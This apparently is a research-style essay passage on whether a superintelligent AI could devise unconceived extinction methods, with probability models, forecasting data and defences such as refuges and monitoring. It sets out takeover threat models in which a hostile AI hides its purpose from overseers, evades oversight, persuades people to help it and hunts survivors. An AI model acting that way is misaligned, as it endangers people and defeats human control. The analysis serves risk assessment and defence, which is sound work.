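For an ordinary laboratory, a failure rate of 89 percent isn't a serious problem. If each design has a 10.9 percent chance of success and the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in n tests is

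1 − 0.891ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent at n = 26. A laboratory can run 26 tests side by side. The arithmetic is much worse for a plan that has to work the first time. If it needs three untested parts, each with a 10.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all three work is 0.109³, or about 1 in 770.

The model did better when it started from something that already worked. In another experiment, it redesigned the parts of antibodies that bind their targets. In one set of 182 redesigned sequences, 70 percent still bound, as did 66 percent in another set of 272. The better starting point may not fully explain the gap, because the tasks differ in other ways too. But even at 70 percent, a plan with ten untested parts would work just under 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). Real parts may succeed or fail together, which would raise these odds, and an AI could choose a plan with fewer new parts.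 Still, I expect a superintelligence without a laboratory to prefer methods close to what people have already built.

A drug-discovery model has also proposed harmful substances. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported testing whether their own software could be misused. Within hours, it proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and many appeared to be new. The known weapons suggest that the predictions had some basis. But the researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones are as toxic as predicted, and the protein results are a reason for caution. A new poison would also not be an extinction method by itself, since it would still have to reach everyone, and it would belong to a category of weapon people have known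 for over a century.

An experiment that Arbital mentions shows what an AI can gain by testing real objects. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described it in a 2002 paper on what they called the evolved radio. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from real transistors connected through switches. The algorithm changed the connections at random, measured the signal and kept the circuits that scored best. Some of the winning circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them instead of oscillating on their own. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

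The algorithm had no understanding of radio. It found the trick because each trial took place in a real room, where a computer was giving off radio waves that nobody had thought to include in the problem. A simulation of the transistors alone would have left out those waves, and even a very intelligent designer with only that simulation could not have used them. The result surprised Bird and Layzell, but they later worked out what the circuits were doing. The trick was also fragile, because it relied on equipment that happened to be nearby.

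In all these cases, people had chosen the goal and decided what would count as success. A person who gave an AI the goal of killing people would do the same. But with the ozone layer, the hard part was thinking to ask what happened to CFCs after they left the spray can. There is much less evidence about whether AI would ask questions like that unprompted.

### Playing without a rook

An AI that had found a method would still have to carry it out, probably with far fewer resources than the people trying to stop it. Chess gives an unusually exact measure of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. The engine Leela Chess Zero has played over a million such games against people.

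Leela Chess Zero lost only two of 18 games to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman when it played without a knight, according to the project's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). It then played Awonder Liang, a stronger grandmaster rated 2687 (forum thread, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*). The project's *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (2025) gives the score of that match, and its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers games without a rook.

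| Missing piece | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's share of the points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Liang | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Knight | Liang | Longer | 0, 3, 1 | 38% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
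| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

A grandmaster with an extra rook would beat almost any human opponent, so these are remarkable scores. But Leela's advantage depended heavily on how fast the games were. Liang lost six games at the fastest time control and none of the four slower ones. The two rook results look similar only because the opponents in the slow games were far weaker. Leela's play corresponded to a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the engine, so anyone who can win slow games with an extra knight has some "fair time control" at which the match would be even.

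The handicaps are also smaller than they sound. By the usual piece values, a rook is worth 5 of the 39 points each side starts with, so Leela without a rook still has 87 percent of what its opponent has. An AI on a few rented servers would control far less than 1 percent of the world's resources. A comparable handicap in chess would leave the engine with little more than its king, and any competent beginner would beat it.

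A closed game like chess can't show whether a smarter player would discover something new about the world. Both players know every rule, so neither can discover that a bishop has an unknown ability. Leela's developers also trained a special network for games with missing pieces, so it had practised playing with its handicap. Nobody could give an AI that kind of practice at exterminating humanity. Leela's opponents had to stay in the game and play alone, whereas people facing a real threat could call for help or cut off the power.

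Some of these differences favour the AI, however. An AI could use the resources it has to earn money and buy more, and it could persuade people on the other side to help it. Leela can do neither in a chess game. The chess results support the fairly modest conclusion that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a moderate shortage of resources, especially when the other side has little time to think.

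### A century of technology in a decade

Today's models are a poor guide to what an AI workforce could discover if it kept growing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Human research effort grows by a few percent a year. They estimate that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do has been growing more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, an AI workforce that did 1 percent as much research as humans would match them in about 18 months and soon do far more.

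They expect the dangers of such a century to include new weapons of mass destruction, and they allow for others that nobody can anticipate.

Almost twelve years passed between Szilard's idea of a chain reaction and the first atomic explosion. At ten times the speed, it would have taken 14 months. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's theory that CFCs destroy ozone and the treaty that restricted CFCs. If chemists learned to invent ten times faster, diplomats would not necessarily negotiate that much faster too.

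Laboratories and factories might not keep up either. Suppose that a fraction f of a century's research time goes on waiting for experiments and construction, and the rest on thinking. If AI makes the thinking a times as fast and the waiting b times as short, the century takes

100 × ((1 − f)/a + f/b) years.

If waiting for experiments and construction takes up 30 percent of the time and AI makes thinking a thousand times as fast, a century's work still takes about 30 years. To finish it in ten, AI would also have to make the experiments and construction about three times as fast, or eight times as fast if waiting takes up 80 percent of the time. Nobody has measured this share for science as a whole, and it must vary widely between fields. It is close to zero in number theory and very high in research on ageing, where a trial may have to last as long as the animals live.

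MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical work would slow progress, but they think AI could speed up much of that work. Robots could staff laboratories day and night, and better simulations could replace some experiments. The protein tests partly support this view, since the laboratory tested 322 designs in one round instead of one after another. Running tests in parallel helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when the process itself is slow, as with CFCs, which take years to drift up to the ozone layer.

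A tenfold speed-up seems plausible to me in some fields and very unlikely in others. An AI could probably find methods early if they use existing products in new ways or follow from well-tested theories, because these would avoid most of the delay of building and testing. Methods that depend on new materials, new organisms or unfamiliar physics would have to wait for that work.

The faster century also depends on most of the world's laboratories and factories working on it openly. An AI that had to hide its purpose could use only a small share of them, and each failed experiment would give people another chance to notice. If it took control first, it could use them all, but by then known methods would probably be enough to cause extinction. Open research might instead produce a dangerous method, as it did the nuclear chain reaction, through an AI that was only helping scientists. People would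 then learn of the method at about the same time as any AI that wanted to use it.

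## How unconceived methods change estimates of AI risk

If a superintelligence found an extinction method that nobody had described, the risk could rise a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how likely the superintelligence already was to succeed.

Suppose that a hostile AI exists, where "hostile" also covers an AI that has nothing against people but pursues something that would kill them. Let k be the chance that it can cause extinction by conceived methods, and u the chance that it can do so by unconceived ones. It fails only if both kinds of method fail. If the two are independent, the chance of that is (1 − k)(1 − u), so the AI succeeds with probability

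1 − (1 − k)(1 − u).

Nobody knows u, but setting it at 0.5 shows how the formula behaves. Someone who thinks known methods are already enough might put k at 0.9, which makes the total 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, only slightly higher than k. Someone who thinks people are too numerous and scattered for any known method to kill them all might put k at 0.05, which makes the total 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, about ten times k.

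A new method makes a difference only where known methods would have failed. If k is 0.9, known methods fail 10 percent of the time, so new methods can add at most 10 percentage points. If k is 0.05, they can add up to 95. The people most afraid of AI therefore need this argument least. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky that AIs could win with known methods, and who expects their victory to end in extinction, could ignore unconceived methods and keep nearly the same estimate.

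Both totals apply only if the hostile AI exists. The overall risk is each total multiplied by h, the chance that somebody builds such an AI and it is hostile. If h is 10 percent, including unconceived methods raises the estimate from 9 to 9.5 percent in the first case and from 0.5 to 5.25 percent in the second. A reader who thinks h is one in a thousand can accept the rest of the argument and still not be very worried.

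It matters which AI h refers to. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, divides AI extinction into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. He notes that some early AIs will have bad aims but be too weak to hurt anyone. But if the second step refers to the first AI *capable* of killing everyone, the third step is certain by definition. Anyone estimating k and u has to specify the AI and its resources first, because a single escaped copy and a hundred million copies would have very different chances of killing everyone.

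The formula also leaves out AIs that are not hostile. An obedient AI could invent a useful product with a deadly side effect, as chemists did with CFCs, and that risk would have to be added separately.

### Why k and u move together

The assumption of independence is probably false, because weak governments, poor monitoring and an AI that already runs the factories would all make it easier to kill people by any method, whether or not humans have thought of it. The table gives the total for the same two cases under different assumptions about how much the successes overlap.

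| Case | Known methods only | Independent | As much overlap as possible | As little overlap as possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0.9, u = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| k = 0.05, u = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If the old and new methods overlap as much as possible, the total is the larger of k and u. In the first case, the new methods work only where old ones would have worked anyway, so they add nothing. In the second case, the total is still ten times k, so the overlap hardly lowers the estimate of someone who started with a low k.

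A different kind of dependence does help. That person's reasons for a low k may also be reasons for a low u, in which case 0.5 was the wrong value for u.

Suppose k, the risk from known methods, is 0.05 because 8 billion people live in very different places and can adapt. An unconceived method would have to kill the same people, so u, the risk from unconceived methods, should also be low. The exception is if there is reason to expect a new method to overcome their dispersal, as deliberately heating the planet might. If u is also 0.05, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, so unconceived methods nearly double the risk instead of multiplying it by ten.

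If k is 0.05 because governments have prepared for every known method, u could stay high, since some of their defences would do nothing against a new one. The tenfold increase is therefore most believable in a world that, unlike the present one, has defended itself well against known dangers.

### Counting by agent or by method

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are the obvious place to look for an existing allowance for unconceived methods. He gave 1 in 10 to AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-caused risks, and 1 in 50 to other human-caused risks, a group that includes nanotechnology, lasting dystopias and microbes brought back from other planets.

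Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6. *Critical review of The Precipice* points out that most of the risk left after AI and engineered pandemics comes from his "unforeseen" and "other" categories.

Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is an estimate of the risk from an agent, so it already covers every method such an AI might use, including those nobody has thought of. Adding 1 in 30 for unconceived methods, to get about 13 percent, would count them twice. Suppose that 6 of Ord's 10 percentage points came from conceived methods and 4 from unconceived ones. (He gives no such split.) Adding another 4 points for unconceived methods would give 14 percent, when the total should still be 10 percent.

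An estimate made by adding up the probabilities of specific methods should include an extra allowance for unconceived ones. If an analyst gives 2 percent to an AI using disease, 1 percent to nuclear war and 1 percent to heating the planet, the total of 4 percent leaves nothing for a method outside the list. The RAND study worked through a list of this kind but did not assign probabilities. It is worth finding out how someone arrived at a figure before adjusting it for unconceived methods.

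Ord does not define precisely which AI catastrophes his 1 in 10 estimate covers. If a murderous person asked an obedient AI for a new method and used it, the deaths might count under AI, under unforeseen risks or, by an oversight, under neither. Ord also warns that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 percent. An error of a few percentage points from double counting is well within that range.

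### What forecasters leave over

Another way to estimate a catch-all category is to ask people for the total risk and the risk from each named cause, and see what is left. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, collected both kinds of estimate in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 80 were experts. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and then forecast again.

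The tournament defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which is a little looser than everyone dying. These are the median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the superforecasters' figures come from a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
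| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes | 0.0043% | not included here |
| Sum of the above | 0.47% | 4.56% |
| Total, as a separate question | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' named causes account for less than half of their total estimate of extinction risk, and the remaining 0.53 percentage points are more than their whole estimate for AI. The experts' named causes leave about 1.4 points unaccounted for, or a quarter of their total. Both groups seem to have reserved a lot of probability for causes they didn't name.

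But the leftover could appear even if no forecaster had reserved any probability for unconceived causes, because the medians for each cause need not sum to the median total. If three forecasters each give 1 percent to a different one of three known causes and zero to the other two, the median for every cause is zero, and so is the sum of the medians. Yet every forecaster's total is 1 percent, so the median total is also 1 percent. The gap comes entirely from their disagreement about which known cause is dangerous.

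The questions also went to different people. The organisers feared that discussing extinction by pathogens would produce dangerous ideas, so they left it out of the main tournament and asked about it in a separate survey. Williams reports that only seven biorisk experts answered the final round. Some familiar dangers, such as human-caused climate change, do not have their own row in the table, so they may account for part of the leftover.

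The forecasts for smaller catastrophes make it look even less likely that the leftover extinction risk is a considered estimate for unnamed causes. For the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, the superforecasters gave 4 percent to nuclear war, 2.13 to AI, 1.8 to pathogens and 0.05 to non-human causes, which adds up to 7.98 percent out of a total of 9.05. Only 12 percent of the total is left over, against 53 percent for extinction. It seems more likely that people find it hard to keep very small numbers consistent than that superforecasters think unnamed causes are unusually deadly. One reader of the Institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An Institute employee replied that tournament participants were probably less affected, but nobody had tested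 that.

The AI row also includes unconceived methods. Teams with low forecasts for AI stressed logistics in their written reasons. One mentioned the two million people of the Sahara and roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. Another team recorded the reply that AI would be capable of "developing technologies not currently contemplated". This is an instance of the dispute about k and u, and the forecasters' numbers for AI already include whatever weight they gave the reply.

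Those numbers also limit u. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. If a forecaster with that estimate thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such an AI would be hostile, the chance that a hostile one succeeds by any method can be at most 10 percent, and so can u. To put u at 50 percent, the forecaster would have to raise the extinction estimate to at least 5 percent or become much more confident that the AI will be friendly.

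### Later evidence on the forecasters

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved much towards the other in four months of discussion. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that people start from a general sense of how fragile the world is, and that their estimates for particular causes partly reflect it. If so, we can learn little about how many causes they think are missing by subtracting one estimate from another.

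Results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were in by September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assumed slow progress, but it does not show whose extinction estimate is better, because forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions was unrelated to their views on long-range risk.

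The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem with medians in a survey of another panel in May and June 2026 by calculating each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk before taking the median. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of people. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the experts' median estimates are a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, a 15 percent chance of one from any cause, and a 67 percent share of the total risk from AI. If AI advances slowly, AI's share is about 30 percent.

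The other third includes ordinary nuclear wars and pandemics, so it still isn't a catch-all. Some of the experts who gave AI a large share argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. This widens the agent category further and leaves even less for a separate allowance to cover. Measuring a catch-all properly would require asking each forecaster directly about causes that are on no list, and then how much of that risk they had already counted under AI.

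### Counting what appears only once

Ecologists have a formula for a similar problem. Suppose someone catches 20 fish in a lake and finds nine species, five of which appear only once. How likely is it that the next fish belongs to a species that is not yet in the net? The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, is

(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of fish) = 5/20 = 25 percent.

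To see why, suppose that one of the 20 fish, picked at random, had been caught last. Five of the 20 are the only members of their species, so there is a 5 in 20 chance that the last fish would have been a new species when it was caught. So if many species have been caught only once, there are probably more to find. If every species had been caught several times, the estimate would be zero.

The same formula can't be applied to extinction methods, though an estimate would be very useful. It requires a sample of human extinctions, and there have been none, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

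Someone might use discoveries of grave dangers in place of extinctions, but the estimate would then depend on how they grouped the five historical cases: the chain reaction, the burning atmosphere, ozone loss, nuclear winter and mirror bacteria. If each is its own species, all five appear once and the estimate is 5/5, or 100 percent. If the three that involve nuclear weapons count as one species, only ozone loss and mirror bacteria appear once, and the estimate falls to 40 percent. If the species are "weapons" and "everything else", both appear more than once and the estimate is zero. Dangers have no natural division into kinds like the fairly clear division of fish into species.

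The cases are not a random sample either. The lake also stays roughly the same while someone fishes in it, whereas each new technology adds possibilities that did not exist before. A superintelligence would search for methods that work rather than draw them at random, so it could use one that is extremely rare among all possible methods. Even if we knew exactly how often new dangers turn up, we would not know how many of them could kill everyone. Good–Turing shows that a sample contains evidence about what is missing from it, but we cannot use it to calculate u.

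### When somebody names a new method

When somebody describes a method that was not on the list, people have to decide what to do with the catch-all, whatever its initial size. Philosophers call becoming aware of a new possibility *awareness growth*. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a person finds out whether a possibility they had already considered is true. The standard rule for updating probabilities does not cover awareness growth, because a possibility that someone has never considered has no probability to update.

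The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, in which a person who learns of a new possibility gives it some probability and keeps the ratios between the old ones the same. Suppose Anna thinks that if an AI kills everyone, there is a 0.6 chance that it uses disease and a 0.4 chance that its industry ruins the environment. She then hears of a third method and gives it 0.1. To keep the ratio of 3 to 2, she lowers the others to 0.54 and 0.36.

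If Anna had started with 0.48 for disease, 0.32 for industry and 0.2 for a catch-all, she could take the new method's 0.1 out of the catch-all and leave the other two unchanged. Either way, these numbers are shares of the cases in which an AI kills everyone, so hearing of the new method has changed her view of how that might happen but has not, so far, changed her estimate of the total risk.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality does not always require keeping the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses when a new one is added. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had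 not thought of. This changes the ratio by making an affair much less likely compared with friendship, because friends planning a party would behave just as you saw.

The same can happen with extinction methods. If Anna hears of the RAND team's finding about deliberately heating the planet, she may decide that methods using heavy industry are more plausible in general. She might then raise the probability of the industrial method she already knew about relative to that of disease, which would violate reverse Bayesianism.

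When somebody names a new method, it leaves the catch-all, but the discovery is also some evidence that unnamed methods are common, which is a reason to make the catch-all bigger. Which effect is larger depends on what Anna expected. If she had expected scientists to identify about one new danger of this kind every 20 years, then hearing about mirror bacteria in 2024 should not have alarmed her much. If she had expected none, she should reserve more probability for methods still unnamed, and her estimate of total risk should probably rise too.

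People can check their own estimates of AI risk by tracking how they change over time. Someone whose total rises every time a new method appears in the news has been setting aside too little probability for unconceived methods. If that probability is about right, some discoveries should raise the total, and the long periods between them should lower it.

### Listing ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the list round. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false, and they describe four main ways in which that could happen:

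- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger gets through all of them. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

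0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 percent.

Each layer would need about a 68 percent chance of holding to bring the risk below 1 percent, and about an 82 percent chance to bring it below 0.1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk.

This method is appealing here because it doesn't require anyone to name a way of killing people. Cappelen and colleagues ask critics who call stories about destruction speculative to explain how humanity will survive, and argue that these explanations are no less speculative. For example, a ban would have to hold for a very long time against companies and countries with strong reasons to break it. AI systems might come into conflict with people over resources or over people's attempts to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful.

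The layers can fail together. A race between companies could defeat a ban, rush the work on alignment and weaken oversight. Cappelen and colleagues account for this by estimating each layer's chance of failure assuming the earlier ones have failed. If the first layer has a 50 percent chance of failing and each of the next three then has an 80 percent chance, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26 percent, roughly four times the earlier figure.

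A list of survival stories also needs a catch-all for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding more ways to survive can lower the risk estimate, because a fifth layer of protection with a 50 percent chance of holding would halve it. Listing more ways to die has the opposite effect, since each new item raises the estimate.

One familiar candidate for a fifth layer is that a powerful and hostile AI might try to kill everyone and fail because it is so hard to do. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so they in effect place this possibility under the technical plateau. But someone can think that people are too scattered to exterminate without predicting that AI research will stall. Cappelen and colleagues also consider survival over a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the permanent loss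 of human autonomy as failures to survive, so the risk they describe is broader than extinction.

The missing layer is whether a hostile AI would succeed in causing extinction, which depends on k, its chance of success with known methods, and u, its chance with unconceived ones. If the four original layers fail 6.25 percent of the time and k is 5 percent, the risk of extinction from known methods alone is about 0.3 percent. Adding unconceived methods with u at 50 percent raises the risk to about 3.3 percent, assuming the two kinds of method succeed or fail independently. If k is 90 percent, the same u raises the risk only from 5.6 to 5.9 percent.

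Unconceived methods would affect the other layers unevenly. They make no difference to a ban that works, or to an AI that has no wish to hurt anyone and takes care not to. They somewhat weaken the protection from a technical plateau, because an AI that found a method that needs few resources could be dangerous at a lower level of ability. They weaken oversight most, at least where it depends on people recognising preparations for an attack.

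## Protection against methods nobody has thought of

People who watch for the preparations they expect an attacker to make would probably miss a new kind of attack, but they might still survive it. A village with a year's food in store is safer whether drought, disease or war ruins its harvest.

There may also be defences that nobody has thought of. If extinction methods that humans have not described are possible, then undescribed vaccines, filters and detectors presumably are too, and AI could search for both. OpenAI uses a phrase from its president, Greg Brockman, "defenders window", for a limited period when the most advanced AI can help defenders. The designers of the HAWK signature scheme had a small window of this kind, because the people whose AI found its weakness told them first. OpenAI expects models from other developers to approach today's best and become widely available, which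 would give attackers similar help. If the attacker were itself the most advanced AI, defenders might never have a window.

Attackers have the advantage that one success is enough. Suppose an attacker finds n new methods, and defenders have an independent chance d of stopping each one. The chance that they stop them all is

dⁿ.

If defenders stop any single method 90 percent of the time, they stop all of ten methods only 35 percent of the time. They also have to put each defence in place, which can take far longer than inventing it. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case of smallpox was in 1977.

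Defenders have advantages too. At the start they control nearly all the world's laboratories, factories and computers, and they can prepare openly for years. One defence can also stop many attacks. For example, a good air filter removes germs that nobody has identified, so the number of different germs an attacker could make hardly matters. The formula above therefore understates how well such defences work.

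Although an attacker needs only one successful method, defenders can prevent extinction by ensuring that one viable group of people survives. Saving billions of lives would require protecting people everywhere.

### Listing what people need

The possible causes of a catastrophe may be endless, but people need fairly few things to stay alive. Researchers can therefore list the ways people could come to harm without knowing every possible cause.

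*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system, the way the damage spreads around the world, and people's failure to prevent or limit it. A *critical system* is anything whose serious disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. These range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems, food supplies and power networks. For example, if people fail to deflect a large asteroid, the impact spreads dust through the air, and the food system fails because crops get too little sunlight.

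A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and ruin harvests. Avin and colleagues suggest that governments consider all three dangers together, because a way of producing food without sunlight would help against any of them. It would also help against any danger nobody had thought of that darkened the sky.

The discovery of the ozone hole shows how monitoring can help protect people from an unforeseen danger. British scientists found the hole, which no theory had predicted, because they had measured the ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s. Other scientists then worked out the cause. Monitoring helped partly because the damage built up over years, which gave governments time to act. Instruments might detect a sudden attack too late for the warning to be useful.

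A list of effects can be complete and still not help much. Every extinction method has to stop people from living or having children, so a list with those two entries would be complete, but nobody could design a defence from it. More detailed entries are more useful but more likely to leave gaps. "Infectious disease" covers mirror bacteria, for instance, but many of the usual defences against disease rely on the immune system, which mirror bacteria might evade. Isolation and clean air would be more likely to help, because they keep an organism away from people whatever it is made of.

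Avin and colleagues list dozens of critical systems and suggest combining them with different ways harm could spread, to find dangers that nobody has studied. They admit that even a full search could miss "black swans". Their framework covers disasters that kill a large share of humanity, most of which would leave survivors.

### Three layers of defence

Three Oxford researchers take up the question of survivors. According to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), a danger has to get through three layers to kill everyone. People can *prevent* a catastrophe from starting, *respond* before it becomes global, or be *resilient* enough that some of them survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

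p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.9 and e is 0.2, so that p is 1.8 percent. Lowering g by 0.1 reduces p to 1.6 percent. Lowering e by 0.1 instead halves e, which also halves p, to 0.9 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three numbers people can halve most cheaply. With a large enough budget, investing in all three layers is usually best, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out.

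A method nobody has thought of is harder to prevent or respond to than a known one. People cannot ban a substance they have never heard of, and they may lose time working out what is happening. Some general measures would still help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early, keeping response teams ready, and making sure that the disaster cannot disable the response. For example, they advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. They also recommend regular searches for new dangers, in organisations where warnings will reach decision-makers.

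Their formula treats each danger separately and leaves out how one layer can affect another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

General preparation may be worthwhile even if no extinction method ever appears. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson expects AI to make such accidents more common, and thinks a country that recovers from them quickly could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. The accidents Jackson describes are far smaller than extinction, however, and a country could be very good at restoring its power supply and still be unable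 to keep anyone alive after a worldwide attack.

### A refuge under the ground

The philosopher Karim Jebari, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, proposes "isolated, self-sufficient, and continuously manned underground refuges". People would have to live there all the time because an alarm might come too late. If a disease spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, people who entered the refuge afterwards could carry it in.

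A hypothetical refuge houses 1,000 people and stores five years of food, about 1,280 tonnes at 0.7 kg of dry food per person per day. It also has its own water and power, filtered air, seeds and tools. How much the refuge protects them depends on how a danger reaches people. The table uses the five types that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish.

| How the danger reaches people | Example | What the refuge can do |
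| --- | --- | --- |
| People carry it with them | A pandemic | Protect them well, if nobody brings it in. |
| It ruins the places where people live | Years without harvests | Protect them until the food runs out. |
| It is everywhere at once | A poison throughout the air | Protect them if the filters work and the air eventually clears. |
| It removes an ability that people need in the long run | A collapse from which civilisation never recovers | Preserve some knowledge and tools. |
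| Somebody looks for the survivors | A hostile AI | Hide them for a while. |

The measures in the first three rows help even if nobody knows the exact cause. The refuge would protect people from an unknown disease in much the same way as from a known one, and it would protect them from darkness regardless of what blocked the sun. But if a machine economy heated the planet permanently, the refuge would only postpone their deaths, unless they could produce everything they needed indefinitely.

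An intelligent adversary is a much greater threat to the refuge than an accident, because it can choose where to strike. Suppose the refuge has 20 parts that could contain a fatal flaw, such as the air supply, the water or the loyalty of the staff. Each has an independent 5 percent chance of being flawed. An accident that affects one part at random has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone inside. An adversary that can examine all 20 parts and exploit any flaw it finds succeeds with probability

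1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

The refuge is the same in both cases. An adversary could also try again after a failure, or wait for the food to run out.

Keeping a refuge secret would help, but people have to dig it, supply it and choose its residents, and a capable AI might find records of this work. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside experts to inspect the refuge for flaws. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an agent determined to leave no survivors can anticipate people's plans to survive and respond to them.

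They also report the philosopher Nick Beckstead's objection that new refuges would add only a little protection, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some. This objection seems stronger for a pandemic than for years of darkness, since submarines carry only a few months' food and most isolated peoples depend on the plants and animals around them.

Refuges are therefore most useful against unforeseen methods that nobody is directing, such as a side effect of an obedient AI's invention, or a disease that a murderous person releases and then cannot control. They are least useful after an AI has taken over the world, because the survivors would have no safe place to return to.

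### Safety rules and the threats they name

Current safety rules for AI developers mostly start from particular threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators can test for it by asking novices to simulate the main steps with and without a model's help, then comparing how often they succeed.

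According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the companies in the forum agree on three areas to test: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Testing whether a model can act without human help is relevant whatever method of attack a hostile AI would choose. The weapons tests are narrower. Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons, but evaluators who test only known routes could easily miss a model that could find new ones.

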